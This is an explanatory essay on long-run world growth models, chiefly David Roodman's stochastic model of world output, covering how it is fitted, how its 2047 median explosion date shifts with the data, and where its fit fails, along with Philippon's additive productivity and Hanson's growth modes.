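A newer account also has steps, but growth slows down between them. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2023) argues that total factor productivity grows by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage as economists usually assume. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If the US level in 1947 is set to 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 every year. That was about 2.5% growth at first, but only about 1.25% once productivity had doubled, 40 years later.

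In Philippon's model, productivity rises by a fixed amount each period. That amount is a shrinking share of the total, so B is −1 in the growth equation used for population and output. The model explains the slowdown in American productivity growth without assuming that people have become less inventive, and it forecast productivity better than the exponential model in all 23 countries Philippon tested.

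The amount added to productivity each year has changed only a few times. To go back further than 1890, Philippon used British income per person as a rough guide to productivity at the technological frontier, with US data from 1930 on. The table sets productivity in 1930 at 1, and its last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Added per year | Growth at the start | Growth at the end | Average growth |
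|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.00105 | 0.35% | 0.21% | 0.27% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.0046 | 0.94% | 0.48% | 0.66% |
| 1930–2020 | 0.0418 | 4.4% | 0.88% | 1.7% |

Average growth and the typical level of productivity both rise about sixfold from the first period to the last. Comparing only these averages would give a B of about 1, Kremer's value, even though B is −1 within each period, so here too a series of jumps would look like a smooth trend.

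The size of the last jump is uncertain. Annual gains rise ninefold in the combined series but only about three- to fourfold in US data alone, so much of the jump comes from switching between countries' data. The method also doesn't account for changes in working hours before 1890.

The LessWrong post *Report likelihood ratios* criticised Philippon's original paper for not stating how much more probable the data were under one model than under the other. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) make that comparison in *Is Growth Additive?*. They start by giving the exponential model a 90% probability. The US data barely change this until the 1970s, then push it close to zero. The result holds when the trend can jump at unknown dates. Ireland is an exception, and China's record is ambiguous because its productivity took off around 1980. They claim only that constant gains are a useful approximation,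 and say they could not reject models that curve upwards more weakly than the exponential one. The abstract of their National Bureau of Economic Research working paper claims strong evidence for the United States only.

These results concern productivity, not total output, which also depends on population and capital. So they don't contradict the long rise in the growth of world output, but they do change what to expect next. If the gain stays at its present size, productivity growth will drop to about 0.5% a year by 2100 and keep falling towards zero. Philippon allows for new jumps, but puts their chance at 1% a year at most. At 1%, the chance of at least one jump in a century would be 63%.

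The dates of the jumps cannot make that forecast more exact. The gaps between 1650, 1830 and 1930 are 180 and 100 years. If they kept shrinking at that rate, the next jump would have come around 1986 and the series would converge in 2055, but Philippon found no US break after the 1930s. The 2022 version of his paper dates the first two breaks to the late 1600s and the early 1800s. If they fell in 1690 and 1810, both gaps would be 120 years and the series would not converge.

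### Why steps leave the forecast open

Growth in steps can still lead to a singularity, even though growth within each mode is only exponential. If new modes keep arriving, each much faster than the last, output becomes infinite in finite time, as in hyperbolic growth. Roodman made this point about Hanson's forecast, noting that the revolution after the next one could come within days and bring a doubling time of seconds. Suppose the next mode doubles output every two weeks, each mode lasts nine doublings and each is 150 times as fast as the one before. The next mode would then last 18 weeks, the one after it 20 hours, and the third eight minutes, so infinitely many modes would fit into about 18 weeks and a day.

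Hanson's own modes nearly follow such a curve. Output doubled 8.9 times under hunting before the growth rate doubled 7.9 times, and it doubled 7.6 times under farming before the growth rate doubled another 7.2 times. Dividing the doublings in the growth rate by the preceding doublings in output gives B values of 0.89 and 0.95. Hanson thought the economy would probably reach physical limits within a few decades of the next mode, so he did not expect the series to continue forever.

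If the agricultural and industrial revolutions were one-off events, they provide very little evidence about whether a third will happen. Garfinkel, who leans towards this view, still thought two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. Roodman gave significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps. Christiano thought the chance of acceleration should depend on how many times output doubles, not on how many years pass, which would make a long period of slow ancient growth weaker evidence against acceleration.

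A theory of what causes the jumps could decide between these views. Roodman said he had seen no simple theory that produces them, meaning an equation that derives the next change in the economy from its present state. Hanson's formula depends on the date instead. Taken literally, it implies that industry existed two million years ago and has been doubling ever since. With a 15-year doubling time, industry's total output could not have fed one person until the 15th century.

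Hanson suggested a way around this. A new mode may need an economy of a certain size or density, or the chance of discovering one may rise with size. Garfinkel pointed to models that do produce a single jump, for example when industry becomes productive enough to draw workers away from farming. In *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, Day and Walter go further by modeling societies that can move through several phases of growth or collapse, and they derive the probability of each switch. Models with steps need more assumptions than a hyperbola, and their forecasts depend on how large the economy must be before the next step becomes possible, which can't be estimated from only two past transitions.

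## Roodman's stochastic model of world output

A curve fitted to past output does not show how far output could have strayed from it by chance, so we cannot tell whether a century of slow growth counts against the curve or how uncertain its end date is. According to Roodman, earlier fits of this kind, such as those in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, evidently come without standard errors.

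Roodman's own paper, written in 2020 and posted on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, makes chance part of the growth process. He offers it as an "outside view", which ignores the details of current trends and uses past changes in the growth rate to estimate how likely future changes are. The inside view starts from those trends, such as slowing population growth, and leads to world growth of 2.5% a year or less by the end of the century.

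### Why shocks must feed into later growth

If growth depends on size, early luck affects all later growth. Adding a random error to each data point, the easiest way to allow for chance, misses this effect. Suppose B is 1 and an economy of size 1 starts out growing by 1% a year. Without shocks, it reaches size 10 after 90 years and becomes infinite after 100. The table shows what happens if a good or bad harvest changes its initial size by 10%.

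| Shock at the start | Size after 90 years if the error is only added on | Size after 90 years if the shock feeds into growth | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10% | 11 | 110 | 91 years |
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 years |
| −10% | 9 | 4.7 | 111 years |

Shocks that feed into growth spread the outcomes widely, and much further upwards than downwards, while errors that are only added on stay small and symmetrical.

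Roodman points out that Kremer's regression, which adds a separate error to each period, is inconsistent. If its rule holds for five-year periods, it cannot also hold for ten-year periods, because a shock in the first five years changes growth in the next five.

Roodman avoids the problem by letting a shock occur at every instant, so the same rule covers both the nine years between the last two points in the GWP series and the 5,000 years between the first two. The mathematician Kiyosi Itô worked out how to do calculus with such shocks in the mid-20th century.

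### The equation and the role of depreciation

The model adds two terms to the growth equation used for population and output:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

Y is GWP in billions of 1990 dollars, and s and B mean the same as before. The constant depreciation rate δ is the rate at which the economy would shrink if nobody reinvested anything, because tools wear out, skills fade and people forget techniques.

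Depreciation creates a threshold. The term s × Y^B is tiny in a small economy, so depreciation outweighs it and the economy shrinks. Above the threshold, growth wins and speeds up. The two are equal when

Y = (−δ / s)^(1/B)

When Roodman fits the model to data from 1 million BCE onwards, the threshold below which an economy would keep shrinking without random shocks is $77 million a year. He puts output in 1 million BCE at only $50 million, or 125,000 people living on $400 each. Shocks could still lift such an economy above the threshold, but its chance of ever taking off is only 2% in the fitted model.

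This is one sign that a single equation cannot cover the whole million years. Roodman mildly prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, because language appeared 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and changed how ideas spread. Output in 10,000 BCE was $1.6 billion, far above that version's threshold of $69 million, and the chance of never taking off falls below one in a billion.

The estimated depreciation rate is very low, about 0.004% a year in the full series. At that rate, half of humanity's productive capacity would disappear in about 17,500 years. Roodman notes that this would be implausible for machines or skills, but makes sense if ideas are what matter in the long run.

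### Turning an explosion into a fall to zero

The equation is hard to handle directly, but a change of variable simplifies it. Let

X = Y^(−B)

so X is 1 divided by Y^B and gets smaller as output grows. If output grows by 1%, X falls by B%. Leaving out depreciation and shocks for a moment, output grows at a rate of s × Y^B, which is the same as s/X. The yearly fall in X is then

B × (s/X) × X = B × s

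X cancels out, so X falls by the same amount every year. When output follows an accelerating curve, X follows a straight line down to zero.

The table applies this to Roodman's GWP figures, using his preferred B of 0.552. It multiplies X by 1,000 to make it easier to read.

| Year | GWP ($ billion) | X × 1,000 | Average growth since the previous date | Fall in X × 1,000 per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
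| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 771 | | |
| 1 CE | 78.4 | 90 | 0.04% | 6.8 |
| 1500 | 274 | 45 | 0.08% | 3.0 |
| 1820 | 741 | 26 | 0.3% | 6.0 |
| 1950 | 5,318 | 8.8 | 1.5% | 13.3 |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 2.1 | 3.9% | 9.7 |

The growth rate rises about a hundredfold, while the pace at which X falls varies by a factor of four to five. In the fitted model, X × 1,000 falls by about 7.2 per century on average. It was 2.06 in 2019, so at that rate it would reach zero about 28 years later, in 2047.

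With depreciation and shocks put back, the equation for X becomes

yearly change in X = c + b × X + random shock, of typical size √(2a × X)

Here a, b and c are constants that depend on s, B, δ and the size of the shocks. The constant c is the steady fall just described, with a small correction for the shocks, and b reflects depreciation. The mathematician William Feller studied this process in 1951, and finance specialists know it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model, after three economists who used it in 1985. It is useful because it has an exact formula for the probability distribution of X at any later time, given its value today, and that formula can be converted back to output.

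The change of variable works only if the typical yearly shock, as a share of output, grows with the economy in proportion to Y^(B/2). Under Roodman's preferred estimates, a typical shock grows from about 0.5% of output in 10,000 BCE to 10% in 2019. Yet in his series, yearly growth has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950. He acknowledges that requiring shocks to grow this way may make the model misjudge how much randomness there has been.

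### What it means for X to be absorbed at zero

X can reach zero, at which point output, Y = X^(−1/B), is infinite. Roodman calls this an explosion. The equation alone does not always determine what happens next. If zero is an absorbing boundary, X stays there and output remains infinite. If it is a reflecting boundary, X immediately rises again and output becomes finite.

Roodman tried both versions, and the absorbing one fitted better in every data set. This is because the estimates of c are clearly negative and the other two terms vanish at zero, so nothing pushes X back up from there. If B were negative, X would reach zero when output did, and absorption would represent the permanent collapse of civilisation.

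Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion to infinite output possible but not certain. The model does allow output to decay instead, if a run of bad shocks pushes it so low that depreciation exceeds investment. But at today's level of output, that would take an enormous run of bad luck.

Other stochastic models also reach infinity in finite time. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) describes goods that arise as combinations of earlier goods. If no goods ever disappear, their number becomes infinite in finite time with probability 1. The paper suggests fitting the model to GDP but does not do it, so of these models only Roodman's has estimates to test.

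### Building the output series

Roodman estimated the model from GWP figures going back to 10,000 BCE, which he calculated by multiplying population by income per person. For dates up to 1400, population comes from McEvedy and Jones, whose earliest figures Garfinkel traced to a single speculative paragraph. Later population figures come from Maddison and the UN. Income comes from Maddison for 1 CE, 1000 and 1500 onwards, and International Monetary Fund growth rates cover the last few years.

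Roodman fills gaps in the income data before 1500 by assuming that income rises in step with population on logarithmic scales. For example, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 168 million in 1 CE. By 1000 BCE it had reached 50 million, which is 68% of the way on a logarithmic scale. He therefore places income in 1000 BCE 68% of the way, also logarithmically, from the assumed subsistence level of $400 to Maddison's $467 for 1 CE, which gives $444.

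His preferred GWP series has 36 values, and 21 of them date from before 1500. Only two of those 21 use Maddison's income estimates. The others rest on population and the rule for filling gaps, so the early part of the series is mostly a population series. Newer work has not supplied the missing income estimates. The world series in Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, updated in July 2026, still begins in 1 CE.

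Roodman gave older figures less weight by multiplying each observation's weight by 1 / (1 + 2h²), where h is its margin of error as a fraction. A figure for 10,000 BCE, with a margin of 100%, counts a third as much as a perfectly accurate one. The weight rises to 47% for 1 CE and 89% for 1700. This reduces the influence of large errors but cannot correct an error shared by all the early figures.

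### Why Roodman did not use De Long's series

De Long, whose GWP series Hanson used, estimated early incomes from population growth. Between the early 19th century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person. De Long assumed this relationship also held before 1820. Since ancient populations grew very slowly, he concluded that their incomes were very low.

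To allow for new goods, he then multiplied the rise in income since 1800 by four, because he estimated that about three quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist then. The table compares the resulting incomes with Roodman's, in 1990 dollars.

| Year | De Long, with new goods | De Long, without new goods | Roodman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 93 | 344 | 400 |
| 1 CE | 109 | 404 | 467 |
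| 1000 | 133 | 494 | 453 |
| 1500 | 138 | 512 | 625 |
| 2000 | 6,539 | 6,103 | 6,057 |

Roodman objects to both steps. De Long took the link between income and population growth from a period when incomes were escaping subsistence, and applied it to one when they were stuck there. His estimates also fit poorly with the figures Maddison later published. In Maddison's figures, income falls slightly between 1 CE and 1000 and then rises strongly by 1500, while in De Long's it rises strongly in the first period and hardly at all in the second.

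Roodman objects to De Long's new-goods adjustment because goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to yearly growth from 1800 to 2000 and nothing to any earlier century, so it makes growth appear to accelerate more. Roodman had no way to measure the earlier gains and left the adjustment out.

The choice of series affects the estimates but not the overall result. When Roodman stopped both series in 2000 to compare them, De Long's data gave a B of 0.52 instead of 0.60 and a median explosion year of 2022 instead of 2031.

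In 2014 De Long reprinted his paper, with additions, as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*. He writes that "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air", by which he means inferring it from population. Settlers with plenty of land and food doubled their numbers every generation, while the world's population grew by only 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Most people must therefore have lived close to subsistence. Skeletons support this, since adult men in preindustrial societies averaged about 63 inches tall, compared with 69 today.

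This is good evidence for Roodman's $400 starting point. It fits his rule for filling gaps less well, because heights show no consistent trend between the invention of farming and the industrial age, while his income figures rise with population. The effect on GWP is small, however, because those figures rise by less than 40% between 5000 BCE and 1300, while population grows 72-fold.

### Fitting the model

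Roodman estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed history most probable. Given output of $741 billion in 1820 and a trial set of parameters, the exact formula gives a probability for every possible level of output in 1870, including the actual $1,128 billion. A computer calculates the probability of the actual output for each pair of neighbouring dates, multiplies these probabilities together, and adjusts the parameters until the product is as large as possible. Each observation depends on the one before it, so if output happens to grow unusually fast in one century, the model predicts faster growth in the next.

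Roodman used his model to simulate thousands of histories in which B was 0.552, then estimated B from each history with both his method and Kremer's. His estimates typically missed by 0.05 and showed no bias. Kremer's typically missed by 0.14 and were slightly too high on average. Roodman's method is therefore more precise if his model is right, but the test cannot show that the model is right, because the simulations assume it.

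Roodman fitted his model to four versions of the data, starting in either 1 million BCE or 10,000 BCE and using either yearly or ten-yearly figures after 1950. He prefers ten-yearly figures because booms and slumps around a trend can make yearly growth appear to fall when output is high, which lowers the estimate of B. The last column, calculated from his estimates, shows the growth rate each version implies for 2019.

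| Data from | Figures after 1950 | B (standard error) | Median explosion year | Growth implied for 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 | 4.9% |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 | 8.5% |
| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 | 4.4% |
| 10,000 BCE (preferred) | Ten-yearly | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 | 7.1% |

B is far above zero in every version, and tests clearly reject steady exponential growth with random shocks. The tests do not compare the model with Hanson's steps, so they provide little evidence about whether the acceleration was smooth.

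The first row is easy to check by hand. With s = 1.49 × 10⁻⁴, B = 0.518 and output of $73,600 billion in 2019, Y^B is about 332. Multiplying by s gives a growth rate of 4.9%, and depreciation takes off less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The time left until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by B times the growth rate:

1 / (0.518 × 0.049) ≈ 39 years

That points to 2058, close to the 2060 from the full calculation. But the preferred version starts from a growth rate more than twice the actual one. Output in Roodman's series grew by 2.9% in 2019, and the World Bank projects 2.5% for 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*).

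### How certain the explosion is inside the model

In the preferred version, the median explosion year has a standard error of 8 years, which gives a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. This range covers only uncertainty about the parameters. Randomness in history adds further spread, and even with the preferred parameters fixed, Roodman's formula implies that 90% of future paths explode between about 2039 and 2059.

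Chance matters much more when the model starts further back. Roodman ran it forward from 10,000 BCE many times. In a sample of 20 runs, one exploded by 3000 BCE, while others had still not exploded by 5000 CE. He compares the early explosion to a world in which someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner. The median explosion year was 1527. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

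In Roodman's fitted model, the chance that output never explodes, starting from its 2019 level, is about 10⁻⁶⁹. The figure is so small because the estimated depreciation is too weak for the economy to have much chance of shrinking back to the threshold. Raising depreciation by one standard error changes the figure to about 10⁻⁵³. Both numbers are far smaller than the chance that the equation is wrong, so neither is a realistic probability, but they show that the fitted model leaves practically no room for steady growth.

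### Why steady growth is the special case

This conclusion looks less strange given growth theory. The standard model, which Robert Solow and Trevor Swan developed in the 1950s, produces steady growth only because it assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, independent of output. Roodman asks what happens if people instead produce every input, including technology, by reinvesting part of output.

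The four inputs in Roodman's example are labour, capital, skills and technology. The inputs and output all start at 1. In each generation, every produced input grows by an amount equal to output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, because it amounts to building a second copy of the economy. Doubling technology as well doubles output again, because everyone can use an idea at once. The table continues his example for one more generation and adds a case in which technology never changes.

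| Generation | Inputs, technology fixed | Output | Inputs, technology produced too | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 42 | 1,764 |

With technology fixed, output doubles every generation. With technology produced like everything else, it grows 4-fold, then 9-fold, then 49-fold.

A little algebra shows why steady growth needs a coincidence. If all the produced inputs have size x, output is x^p, where p measures how much output rises when all of them rise together. Reinvestment makes x grow at a rate proportional to x^(p−1). If p is below 1, growth fades. If p is above 1, it speeds up until it explodes. It stays constant only if p is exactly 1. In terms of output,

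B = (p − 1) / p

In Roodman's example p is 2, so B is 0.5. His estimate of B from 12,000 years of data is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The match is encouraging for the theory, though estimates from the four versions of the data range from 0.43 to 0.63.

One objection is that ideas get harder to find. The parameter φ describes how each advance affects the next. If φ is 0, a given research budget always adds the same amount to technology. If φ is −3, doubling the level of technology cuts what that budget adds to an eighth. Roodman interprets his estimate of B as a φ of about 0.2, with a standard error of 0.18, so ideas have not clearly become harder or easier to find over the very long run.

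For the United States since 1930, however, he calculates a φ of about −3 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. His formula converts that to a B of 0.15, which means growth still accelerates, but much more slowly. Starting from 2019's growth rate of 2.9%, output would become infinite in about 60 years with a B of 0.55 and in about 230 years with a B of 0.15.

An economy in which all inputs are produced can also fail to take off. Roodman simulated two Stone Age economies with plenty of people but little technology, capital or skill, and their starting stocks of these three inputs differed by 0.3%. One fell into a poverty trap. The other barely grew for thousands of years and then, with no change in the model's rules, exploded around 1800, a date Roodman had aimed for in choosing its starting point.

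### Whether output still produces people

All this depends on the premise that output produces every input. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argues that this premise held for the last 10,000 years, because labour, capital and technology all grew as output rose. The premise no longer holds for labour, since richer countries now have fewer children.

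In Roodman's example economy, labour, capital and skills each have an exponent of 0.3, and fixed natural resources have 0.1. If labour no longer responds to output, and technology affects only its own growth, his stability condition implies that output still explodes when φ is above −1.5. Below that, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast the workforce grows. Under these assumptions, the long-run estimate of φ still leads to an explosion, while the American estimate leads to steady growth.

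*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, uses the same algebra to make the sceptical case. It argues that diminishing returns are close to a fundamental principle of economics, and that growth eventually settles down if the exponent is even slightly below 1. If the exponent is above 1, output accelerates towards infinity, so a forecast of explosive growth follows trivially from the choice of exponent. Roodman would accept the mathematics, but he thinks that shared ideas naturally push the exponent above 1 and that steady growth is what needs explaining.

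American income per person really has grown steadily, by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in income growth, which counts against the most natural explanation, a steadily growing population of potential inventors. He concludes that two centuries of steady growth could be a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start of a slowdown.

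## How far Roodman's model can be trusted

The preferred version of Roodman's model puts the median explosion year at 2047, give or take 8 years, but that margin holds only if the data and the equation are right. Roodman tested the data by changing them and refitting the model. Shifting all the ancient figures together hardly moved the date, but adding a few more years of modern data moved it a long way. He also checked how well the equation predicts each output figure from the one before, and it failed this basic test of fit.

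### How the date moves with the data

| Change to the preferred data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Lower all figures by their margins of error | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Raise all figures by their margins of error | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Start in 1 million BCE | 0.63 | 2041 |
| Start in 1 million BCE, use yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Use yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
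| Stop in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Stop in 2000, use De Long's series | 0.52 | 2022 |

To allow for errors in the early figures, Roodman multiplied every figure by e^(−h), where h is its margin of error as a fraction, and then did the same with e^h. Output in 10,000 BCE has a margin of 100%, so it falls from $1.6 billion to $0.6 billion or rises to $4.3 billion, while modern output barely changes. The median date moves by only three or four years.

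This is a narrow test because Roodman raised all the figures. Neighbouring figures therefore keep roughly the same ratio, and growth rates depend on those ratios. Real errors would differ from date to date. The table shows how doubling only the figure for 1 CE changes growth before 1500. Roodman's test raised that figure by more than this.

| Output figures | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 |
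|---|---|---|
| Roodman's own | 0.039% | 0.083% |
| All lowered | 0.041% | 0.113% |
| All raised | 0.036% | 0.054% |
| Only 1 CE doubled | 0.046% | 0.037% |

Growth speeds up in the first three cases and slows in the last, much as it does in Kremer's population series when the figure for 1 CE is higher.

Scaling the figures also does not change the assumptions behind them. Most of the incomes before 1500 come from Roodman's rule that income rises in step with population, and the scaled series still follow that rule closely. Only the switch to De Long's series changes how the early incomes are estimated, and it moves the date by nine years.

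De Long's median explosion date of 2022 has passed. That alone does not refute the fit, since half the simulated paths explode later, but the date was implausible from the start. With a B of 0.52, an explosion in 2022 implies growth of almost 9% a year in 2000. In Roodman's series, the economy grew by 4.9% that year and by an average of 3.1% a year in the 1990s.

### What nineteen more years did

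Roodman's model projects an explosion in 2031 when fitted to his series through 2000, and in 2047 when fitted to it through 2019. The projected explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019, only three years closer after 19 years. His preferred version uses one figure per decade, so two new data points, for 2010 and 2019, moved the date 16 years later.

Part of the shift comes from slow growth. The size of this effect can be calculated from the variable X, which falls in a straight line to zero as output explodes. In the preferred fit, X × 1,000 falls by 7.2 per century. It was 3.02 in 2000, which would put the explosion in 2042. By 2019 it should have fallen to 1.65, but it had fallen only to 2.06, which moves the date to 2047. Slow growth therefore accounts for about five of the 16 years. The other 11 come from the constants, which changed when Roodman added the two new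 points.

A good forecast should also change with new data, but the predicted date should be as likely to move earlier as later. One delay of 16 years could be bad luck. But Davidson, who also studied Roodman's model, notes that the predicted date of very fast growth has kept moving later over the past few decades, so anyone who relied on it would have been misled repeatedly.

The years since 2019 continue the pattern. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world growth of −2.7% in 2020, 6.7% in 2021, and between 3.3% and 3.8% in each of the next three years. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach 2026) reports growth of 3.5% for 2025 and IMF forecasts of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. Extending Roodman's series to 2025 with these growth rates gives output of about $88 trillion in 1990 dollars. With his constants unchanged, that moves the predicted explosion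 to about 2051.

### Where each observation falls in its predicted distribution

Given output in 1820, the fitted model produces a probability distribution for output in 1870, and the actual figure falls at some percentile of that distribution. Roodman calculated this percentile for every observation after the first. If the model is right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each should be independent of the one before.

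| Version | Observations | Probability of such uneven percentiles if the model is right | Probability of such dependence if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE, yearly | 100 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 38 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 BCE, yearly | 97 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 35 | 0.49 | 0.007 |

The versions with yearly data fail the test for evenness. Those with ten-yearly data pass it, but Roodman warns that they may pass only because a smaller sample makes a bad fit harder to detect. No version passes the test for independence. In the preferred version, for example, the percentiles rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall with every observation from 1960 onwards.

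Predicting each figure from the one before is a stricter test than Roodman's comparison of actual output with simulations that start in 10,000 BCE. He found that actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of those simulations. But the simulations spread out enormously over 12,000 years, which makes the model's errors harder to detect, and he chose the constants to fit the actual path, so the path naturally runs near the middle.

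Because of this failure, the standard error of 8 years, which assumes independent shocks, probably understates the forecast's uncertainty. If errors come in long runs, the latest run will probably continue for a while, but the equation starts each forecast from the current level of output without accounting for earlier errors.

These percentiles still contain some hindsight, because Roodman fitted the model to the whole period through 2019 and then used it to judge each observation. To remove it, he refitted the model for each date using only earlier observations. For each date he ran 10,000 simulations that also varied the constants within their margins of error, and he noted where the actual figure fell among them. The early fits often fail for lack of data, and the method becomes stable only around 1500, which leaves about 15 usable dates.

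Output was higher than Roodman's model predicts during the first century of the industrial revolution, and lower than it predicts since 1960. So the model does worst on the two periods that matter most for predicting what comes next, the last great acceleration and the slowdown after it. Roodman notes that richer theories explain these periods better. In the "unified growth theory" of the economists Oded Galor and David Weil, for example, technology raises the value of education, so parents have fewer children and educate them longer, and population growth falls while income keeps rising.

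### Growth since 1960

The next table compares actual growth with the central path of the preferred version, calculated from Roodman's constants. Each row starts from actual output at the beginning of its period, so errors do not carry over from one row to the next.

| Period | Predicted growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.7% | 3.8% |
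| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| 2010–19 | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| 2019–25 | 7.4% | 3.0% |

Predicted growth more than quadruples, while actual growth drops by more than a third. An equation in which growth depends only on size can't match fast growth in a small economy followed by slower growth in a large one. The constants are fitted to the later slowdown as well as the earlier fast growth, so the predictions are too low for the 1950s and 1960s and too high at the end of the period. At 2025 output, the equation gives growth of about 7.9%, more than twice the IMF's forecast for 2026.

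The world's slow growth between 2019 and 2025 is not enough on its own to reject the model. The model's yearly shocks are so large that, by a rough calculation, about one simulated path in five would have grown as slowly. But shocks of that size are hard to believe, since output fell by only 2.7% even in 2020, when a pandemic shut down much of the world economy.

How much the slowdown since 1960 counts against Roodman's model depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Measured in years, the slowdown is a brief deviation of a kind that the model includes. The 65 years since 1960 are about half a percent of the period since 10,000 BCE, and earlier pauses lasted much longer. In Roodman's series, output stayed at $88 billion from 200 to 500 CE. But if doublings matter more than years, as Christiano argued, the slowdown weighs more heavily. Output has doubled about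 3.4 times since 1960, out of fewer than 16 doublings since 10,000 BCE, so the slowdown covers more than a fifth of the range over which growth is supposed to have risen with the size of the economy, and this part of the range has by far the best data.

Output has grown about tenfold since 1960, so with a B of 0.55, growth should have become 3.6 times as fast. Catch-up growth complicates the comparison, since Europe and Japan raised world growth in the 1950s and 1960s, and China did so later. But in the richest economies, as Davidson points out, growth in income per head stopped accelerating around 1900, so for them the model predicts too much growth for 120 years rather than 60.

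### Population and income per head

Roodman also fitted the model to other series, such as income per head, though he thinks it suits them less well. Part of the world's output goes into producing more output, but income per head is not reinvested in this way.

| Series | B (standard error) | Median explosion year, starting from 10,000 BCE | Median explosion year, starting from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
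| World output | 0.55 (0.05) | 1527 | 2047 |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 1831 | 2175 |
| World income per head | 1.70 (0.34) | 6822 BCE | 2028 |
| French income per head | 0.95 (0.26) | 6674 BCE | 2065 |

The population estimate of 0.56 is almost the same as the one for output and about half of Kremer's 1.03. The population curve explodes much later than the output curve because its equation gives growth of only 1.2% for 2019. That is close to the actual 1.1%, but only because the fitted rate keeps rising, the actual rate keeps falling, and the two happened to cross in the 2010s. For 1968, when actual growth peaked at 2.1%, the same constants give 0.8%. The curve implies that population growth will speed up from now on, but the UN expects it to slow, to 0.7% a year by 2100 even on its high projection.

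The fits for income per head are worse. Income barely changed for millennia and then took off within a few centuries, which pushes the estimate of B up to 1.70. With such a strong tendency to accelerate, an economy in the model cannot stay flat for long and should either decline or take off. The threshold between the two is an income of $266 a year. Roodman's series starts at $400, so the median path rises from the start and explodes by 6822 BCE, more than 3,000 years later, when actual income was still close to subsistence.

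Roodman used France to represent the most productive countries because its productivity was close to the highest in both Roman and modern times and its records are unusually good. The French series has only 21 observations, and the 2065 date has a standard error of 43 years, so its 95% range begins around 1980.

The fits are also inconsistent with one another. Output is population times income per head, so output must become infinite no later than income does. Yet the fit to income per head becomes infinite in 2028 and the fit to output in 2047. The gap comes from applying a one-variable equation to a process in which population and income affect each other. Such an equation cannot include the Malthusian mechanism that kept incomes low.

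### An origin that should have failed

The version of Roodman's model that starts in 1 million BCE and uses yearly data after 1950 gives the economy a 97.8% chance of never taking off. When Roodman simulated 99 histories with it, one reached sustained growth and exploded within a quarter of a million years, and all the others declined.

If the model is roughly right, our own history was a lucky exception. No one could have collected the data and fitted the equation in a world that never took off. We would observe a successful history whether success was almost certain or extremely rare, so we cannot infer from humanity's success how likely it was. Roodman mentions this survivorship explanation but also gives a simpler one, that the model is substantially incomplete. For example, the equation leaves out that human groups could adjust their numbers to the food available.

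The 97.8% is also sensitive to the data and assumptions used. With data at ten-year intervals, it falls to 61%, with a standard error of 51 percentage points, so the data hardly constrain it. It also depends on the guess that 125,000 people were alive in 1 million BCE. With Hanson's preferred figure of half a million and the same constants, the chance of never taking off would be only about 0.1%. Roodman found that even Hanson's figure seems to come from a mistake, because multiplying the inhabited area by the population density in its source gives 9.65 million people.

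Survivorship bias matters much less for the forecast. In the preferred version of the model, which starts in 10,000 BCE, failure is so unlikely that luck isn't needed to explain our success. Any bias towards lucky paths would mainly affect the earliest growth, when the economy was close to the threshold, and could not have produced the acceleration of the last few centuries.

### Starting from the growth rate we have

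Davidson's main objection is that the equation uses the size of the economy to predict its growth rate and ignores the current rate. The median prediction for 2020 was 7%, while the richest economies were growing by about 2% and the world economy had averaged about 3.5% over the previous 20 years.

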